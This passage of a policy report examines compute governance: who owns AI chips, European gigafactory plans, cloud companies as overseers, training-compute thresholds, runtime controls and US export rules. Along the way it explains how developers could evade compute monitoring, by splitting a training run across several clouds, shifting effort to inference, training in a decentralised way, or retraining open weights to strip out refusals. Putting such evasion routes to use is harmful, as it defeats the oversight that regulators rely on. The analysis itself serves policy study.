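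The draft would make chips inside China more important. Suppose Alibaba wanted to sell a restricted model to a company in Brazil without publishing it. Alibaba would need Beijing's permission to install the model in Brazil, and its supplier would need Washington's permission to send advanced American chips there. Selling access from China would avoid the need for either permission but use chips that Alibaba also needs at home. Publishing the model would save those chips, but then any cloud company could sell it.

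### Europe's seven gigafactories

Most countries have neither China's chip industry nor companies as large as the American hyperscalers. The European Union plans seven AI gigafactories, large computing centres that will cost about €30 billion in total. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the plan to EU leaders in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*.

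The €30 billion budget is about $35 billion at $1.15 to the euro. Amazon expects to spend that much every eight weeks in 2026, and Meta spent almost exactly that much in the third quarter. At about $86,000 for a Blackwell with its server, network and share of the building, as in the earlier cost example, the budget would buy about 400,000 Blackwells, or one million H100e. That was 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 but will be only about 2% at the end of 2026, and the gigafactories will take years to build.

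The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). If the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, a 15% share would be 7.5 million and cost about $260 billion at the same prices. By 2030 the world will have far more compute, but each dollar will also buy more of it. Von der Leyen estimates that Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty will cost at least €500 billion. Four American companies expect to invest more than that in 2026 alone.

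One million H100e could still handle about 35 chat requests a day for each person in the EU, at the rate used for China. That would be plenty for hospitals, universities and government offices that can't send their data elsewhere, but it would give a European developer less compute than OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025.

Other countries are buying chips too. Nvidia says that "sovereign AI" made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, which would be about $30 billion, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Epoch AI says the term is a marketing one without a clear definition. Private companies usually own these projects, even though governments promote them. A Dutch neocloud, for example, can rent its chips to Microsoft instead of a Dutch hospital unless its contract with the government prevents it.

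### On a country's soil or under its control

An American company's data centre in Frankfurt adds to the compute in Germany, but the German government doesn't decide who uses it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to monitor and run the machines. Germany can tax the data centre, inspect it or cut off its electricity, but it would also need passwords, software and engineers to run a model there against the owner's wishes.

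The new American rule favours American ownership of chips located abroad. A supplier now needs a US licence to export advanced chips to a Malaysian company in Malaysia. A company with headquarters in the US can put the same chips there without a licence, as long as the exporter files reports. Malaysia can still attract data centres this way, but American companies will probably own more of the chips in them.

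Owning chips locally removes only part of a country's dependence on the US. A French cloud company decides whose work runs on its GPUs, and during a shortage it could put French hospitals first. But it still needs Nvidia for replacements and software updates, and the US could require a licence for its next order, as it recently did for Malaysia. The chips it already has would keep working, so the dependence would take a few years to become a serious problem.

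*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's independence by dividing the compute it controls by all the compute it uses. If Germany used a million H100e, of which German companies owned 100,000 and American companies owned the rest, its score would be 10%. If the American companies switched off their chips, the score would rise to 100%, although German users would have lost nine tenths of their computing power. The amount of compute a country controls is therefore a better guide to how well it could cope if the US cut off access. To keep hospitals and power grids running during a cutoff, a government may need only a small part of the chips its citizens normally use, and it can buy those without trying to match Amazon's scale.

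## What can governments control through the companies that own the chips?

A data centre with 50,000 H100s is much harder to hide than a copy of an AI model, because it needs a large building and about 70 megawatts of power. A model file fits on a few hard drives and can cross a border in minutes, so a government can't easily find out who has a copy.

This difference is the basis of compute governance, in which governments observe or regulate AI through chips and data centres. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties that make chips suitable for this. First, governments can detect large AI projects by the chips and electricity they need. Second, a chip's owner can keep others from using it, while it is very hard to stop people from sharing data, algorithms or finished models. Third, computing power is easy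 to measure. Fourth, a few companies dominate key steps in designing and making AI chips.

These properties hold best for very large projects. Eight H100s are enough for 64 conversations at once in the earlier example. They draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as nine American homes, so no government would find them by looking for unusual electricity use.

### Banks, airlines and cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies to check what AI developers say they are training and running. Otherwise, governments would have to take the developers' word for it. The cloud companies' role would resemble that of banks, which identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines, which check passengers' identities and turn some people away. The checks would cover only the few customers who use enough chips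 to build or run the most capable models.

Under this proposal, a cloud company would protect models from theft, keep records of how much computing power each customer used, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. For example, if developers had to notify the government before a very large training run, the cloud company would ask for proof of the notification when a developer ordered the chips. If the developer said it was training ten small models instead, the cloud company could check whether the chips were exchanging data in ten separate groups or in one.

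Record-keeping is the easiest task, because cloud companies need most of the records for billing. They can also close a customer's account, and often do. Protecting models is harder. Heim and colleagues think the usual security measures stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a foreign intelligence service. Blocking a particular model is harder still, because the cloud company would have to look at its customer's code or data to know which model was running.

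The proposal works best when the cloud company and the developer are different companies. Heim and colleagues want it to cover internal use as well, so that Google couldn't avoid it by treating DeepMind as part of itself, but Google would then be checking on its own developers. OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 48% of the five frontier developers' compute at the end of 2025. The other three mostly use their parent companies' chips, so a government would need its own inspectors or an outside auditor for about half of frontier compute.

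### What a cloud company can see

| Information | Who has it | What it shows | Can the customer hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Every cloud company | Who is renting | Yes, with a false identity or a front company |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Every cloud company, for billing | The most computation the customer can have done | Hardly, except by splitting the work between suppliers |
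| Power use, traffic between machines | Cloud companies, for maintenance | Whether the chips are training a model or serving users | Partly, but the work becomes slower |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some cloud companies | A closer estimate of the computation | Partly, but the work becomes slower |
| Code, data, prompts and answers | Normally only the customer | Which model is running, and what for | The cloud company normally can't look |

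Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six cloud companies, think a cloud company could probably distinguish training from chatbot use at large scale, using measurements that many of them already collect. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, and the chips exchange data regularly with each other but little with the outside. A chatbot's chips receive outside requests all day and are busier in the afternoon than at night.

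Researchers have trained programs to recognise ten kinds of AI model from such measurements with 95% accuracy. If ten of a cloud company's 1,000 large customers were secretly training models above a legal limit, a test that was right 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of them but wrongly accuse about 50 others. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud companies also ask customers what they are doing and follow up on doubtful cases.

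None of these measurements shows what a request was about. A chip uses the same power to answer a chemistry homework question as to explain how to make a poison. Newer chips, including the H100, have a secure mode that could help a little. It isolates a computation from the chip's owner and signs a statement about which program ran. A developer might use this to prove, without showing anyone the model, that it had run a required safety test.

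A cloud company can see much more when it sells model output by the token than when it rents out chips. On Amazon's Bedrock, prompts and answers pass through Amazon's systems, and Amazon offers filters for them. When Anthropic rents Amazon's chips to run its own service, Anthropic handles the content and Amazon normally sees only the chips' activity.

### Why training thresholds miss deployment

Laws on advanced AI mostly identify models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and California used the same number in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers.

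A training run of 10²⁶ operations is easy to notice. In 90 days, an H100 at 40% of its 8-bit peak performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, so the run would need about 16,000 H100s. Renting them at the rate OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025 would cost over $60 million. Heim and colleagues give a much higher figure of about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. Slower 16-bit arithmetic explains only part of the difference, since a run using it at that utilisation would need about 38,000. On any of these figures, very few customers rent so many chips for so long.

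Suppose a developer spends the same 10²⁶ operations on inference. The 3,400-token request in the earlier example takes about 6.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so the developer could answer about 147 billion such requests. That would serve 100 million people sending 16 requests a day each for 90 days, and would keep about 27,000 H100s busy for that period.

A cloud company would notice a customer that large, but the developer could divide the work among several clouds and dozens of locations, because each request can be processed independently. The thresholds don't count the operations used to answer requests. If one request in a billion helps someone attack a power grid, it looks like the others in the billing records.

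Harmful use may also need very little computing. An agent task of 500 such requests takes about 12 minutes of one H100's time, which costs the chip's owner less than 50 cents. Any limit on chips or operations that stopped that task would also stop nearly everyone else's work.

Developers can also get around a training threshold by training a model less and using more computing at inference, for example to make many attempts at each answer and pick the best. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴.

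Such a model would be expensive to run. If it wrote 100 answers for every one it showed the user, an H100 could handle about 2,000 requests a day instead of 60,000. A developer that offered it to millions of people would need enough chips to be easily noticed, but a small group that needed only a few thousand answers a day could run it on a few H100s, which would be harder to notice.

Thresholds also become outdated. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, under half the EU's threshold.

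Still, a training threshold can lead to rules on deployment. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold has to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, including those after release. The threshold determines which models these duties cover, but the regulator can't use it to find out how many copies are running, where they are or who is using them.

### Controls on a running model

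Ansari lists 20 measures that governments could apply while a model is running, and judges how ready each one is. Ansari bases these judgments on products that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026.

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| Basic technology already in commercial use (15) | Counting tokens; counting hidden reasoning and reused context; recording which region handled a request; identifying accounts and tracing requests; signing an agent's actions; reporting test results; logging sources; showing the model's reasoning; licensing access; filtering answers; limiting service to certain regions; rate limits; permissions for agents; isolated environments for agents' tools; suspending service |
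| Two to three years away (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a model it uses; proof from secure hardware of what ran |
| Five to ten years away (2) | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for every answer |
| Only an idea (1) | Measuring energy and cost for each request as a means of oversight |

Companies developed most of the 15 controls for their own purposes, such as billing and security. Anthropic, for example, let customers on its lowest tier send up to 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier up to 4,000. If a regulator wanted an unknown customer to start slowly, Anthropic would only have to change that customer's request limit.

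A measure in commercial use can still be inadequate for a regulator. For example, several companies offer reports of safety tests, but none signs the results in a way that outsiders can check. The ratings are also mainly one person's judgment. A second person rated seven of the 20 measures and gave the same rating to five.

Ansari also assesses whom each of the 20 measures would stop, and finds 13 adequate against a user with few skills and little money, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

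The result for states is almost true by definition, since a government that runs a model on its own chips has no reason to send its records to an American regulator. The fall from 13 to six is more worrying in practice, because moderately skilled criminals are much more likely than states to be customers of a cloud company.

A customer who controls a model's parameters can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Rate limits and separate filters can still restrict the retrained model, but only if it runs on someone else's platform.

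Ansari thinks seven of the measures could be central to a national law: counting tokens, identifying accounts, licensing access, filtering answers, limiting regions, limiting rates and suspending service. Most of them depend on the company that runs the model, which needn't own any chips. A regulator that wants ChatGPT to refuse certain requests has to go to OpenAI. Microsoft and Oracle could only withdraw their chips, which would stop harmless requests too.

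Cloud companies already impose some rules on the models they host. When customers use certain advanced models through Google's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Google keeps the prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. A government could require such logs everywhere, but Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveilling communications. Records of chip-hours raise fewer objections because they reveal little about any one person.

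### American rules for chip owners

Executive Order 14110 also applied directly to owners, who had to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak 8-bit performance of 50,000 H100s. Amazon's largest Trainium site had about ten times that capacity at the end of 2025, but President Trump had revoked the order in January of that year.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that came close to what Heim and colleagues wanted. US companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure foreign resellers did the same, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. They would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that "could result in the training of a large AI model" useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand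 Compliance Requirements* explains that a company couldn't have avoided the reporting duty by deliberately not asking.

The reporting duty would have covered only training. If a foreign company ran a finished model for millions of people, the cloud company would have had it in its customer records but would not have had to report it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the rule seems never to have taken effect. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order removed part of the rule's legal basis, though the proposal also relied on an order Trump issued in January 2021.

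The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, limited where owners could put their chips. A US cloud company could get a general permit to build data centres abroad if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the US. It could put no more than a quarter of that power outside the US and 18 close allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. Microsoft, with 3 million H100e, could have placed at most 750,000 in those other countries combined and 210,000 in any one of them. The rule would have let the US government influence how much AI computing power dozens of countries got by regulating a handful of companies.

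The rule was also meant to restrict China's use of data centres in other countries, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The department promised a simpler replacement. In February 2026, it sent other agencies a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but it withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports that officials had considered asking foreign countries to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees in return for chips.

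Members of Congress were also concerned about Chinese companies that rent American chips. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to the news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. Neither bill seems to have become law by early December.

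The administration acted first, with the remote-access rule of November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule (*Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, Inquisitr, 2026). BIS issued the rule but says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

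The new rule measures the computing capacity that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, not the operations in a training run, so it also applies to inference, except for recommendation systems. Its limit is also low. A customer with 760 H100s would need more than six months to reach even the EU's training threshold.

The rule means suppliers and data centres will have to learn much more about customers, though it doesn't order every cloud company to identify them. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A data centre in Malaysia that rents chips to an unknown company in Singapore may therefore have to find out who owns that company, much as a bank would.

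| Measure | What it asked of chip owners or suppliers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Report very large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Customer-identification rule (2024) | Verify foreign customers and report their training of large models | Apparently never completed |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Keep most chips in the US and allied countries | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
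| Global permit rule (draft, 2026) | Get US approval for exports to any country | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act (2026) | Report suspected misuse, if they wish | Apparently still a bill |
| Remote-access rule (2026) | Get a licence to supply data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies | In force since November |

The remote-access rule applies to data centres outside the US. It doesn't seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, because no chip leaves the country. US cloud companies apparently still have no general duty to tell the government who rents large numbers of AI chips in the US, or whether those customers are training or running models.

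### Outside the large clouds

The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to know how most of that compute was used would have to deal with only these seven companies, all of them American. But a run of 10²⁶ operations needed only 16,000 H100s, or 0.08% of the world total, so the 22% that the seven companies didn't own would have been enough for about 275 such runs at once.

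Running a model takes even fewer chips than training one. A company can run a published model on eight H100s of its own, which cost about $360,000 including servers and networking, and some smaller models run on an ordinary home computer. In either case, no cloud company has records to keep. Regulators could still ask chip makers to identify buyers of the larger machines, or require ways of tracking the chips, but they couldn't act through a cloud company.

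New training methods could weaken oversight further. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two. In distributed training, one company uses several data centres that are far apart, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips over the internet and no central company coordinates the work.

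Both are possible because groups of chips can now work independently for longer before they compare results. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes and needs 160 seconds to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the groups had to exchange it every few seconds, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. The INTELLECT-1 project trained a model of this size over the internet and synchronised it only every 38 minutes. At that interval, exchanges over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 7% of the time.

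A developer could use the same methods to hide a large training run. It could rent 1,600 H100s from each of ten cloud companies for 90 days, and each company would see only a tenth of a run of 10²⁶ operations. The companies could discover this by comparing their customers and the internet addresses that the rented machines contact, but they would have to share customer information, which five large companies could do more easily than 500 small ones.

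Decentralised training still needs about as much computing as other training. If INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, at the usual six operations per parameter per token, it took 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Sending a trillion-parameter model over the same one-gigabit connection would take more than four hours, so the method gets much harder as models grow. In 2025, the models that companies had trained this way also did worse on tests than others of similar size.

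Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to keep their lead, because they can adopt any useful new method and apply it to far more chips. By mid-2025, the main startups working on decentralised training had raised a total of about $145 million, roughly what Amazon expects to spend every six hours in 2026. This is a good reason to think that the most capable models will keep coming from large fleets, but a weaker reason to think the same of models that are a year or two behind and may still be dangerous.

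Running a model over the internet is also slow, but because of the delay in each transfer between computers. Suppose ten people each hold a tenth of the model's layers, and every transfer between them takes 50 milliseconds. Each token then takes half a second, so a 400-token answer takes over three minutes. Few people would want a chatbot that slow, but someone with a reason to avoid the large clouds might accept the wait.

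### The owners' bargaining power

If a few cloud companies supply most of the evidence about how customers use AI chips, governments depend on those companies. The companies own the measurement systems, decide what to measure and employ the engineers who understand the results. A regulator might need Microsoft's software soon after fining the company. Governments also want data centres built in their countries, and a company that dislikes a country's rules can build its next one elsewhere.

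A government can more credibly threaten to cut off a small company's access to chips than a large one's. If a government ordered Anthropic's suppliers to switch off its chips, Claude would stop working for hospitals, banks and probably some government offices. Anthropic knows that a government would hesitate to do that except in an emergency.

The Diffusion Rule shows how hard it can be to impose limits on chip companies, though it doesn't prove that their lobbying determines the outcome. Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the rule, but the new administration also had its own reasons to reject it, including a wish to sell more American technology abroad. A year and a half later, the same administration imposed the remote-access rule, which reduces chip suppliers' business.

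Regulating AI through the companies that own the chips can also help the largest of those companies grow. Heim and colleagues expected their proposal to have little effect on competition, because it covers only customers with very expensive projects. That is plausible for record-keeping, but less plausible for rules about who may receive chips. The Diffusion Rule offered US cloud companies a general permit, and the remote-access rule spares companies with US headquarters some of the licences that local buyers need.

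A cloud company that checks on a competitor also has a conflict of interest. To verify Anthropic's activities, Google might collect detailed measurements of how Anthropic trains and runs its models, and these would be very useful to Google DeepMind. A regulator could have the measurements sent straight to its own staff, or it could limit Google's reports to chip counts and dates. With the limited reports, both the regulator and Google would learn less about Anthropic's work.

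Governments could avoid many of these problems by requiring only limited reporting. Every owner, including those that use their own chips, would report where its chips are and which customers or divisions control more than 16,000 H100e. The five hyperscalers together owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, so they could have had at most about 875 such users, and probably had far fewer. A small agency could keep track of that many, and the owners already have this information.
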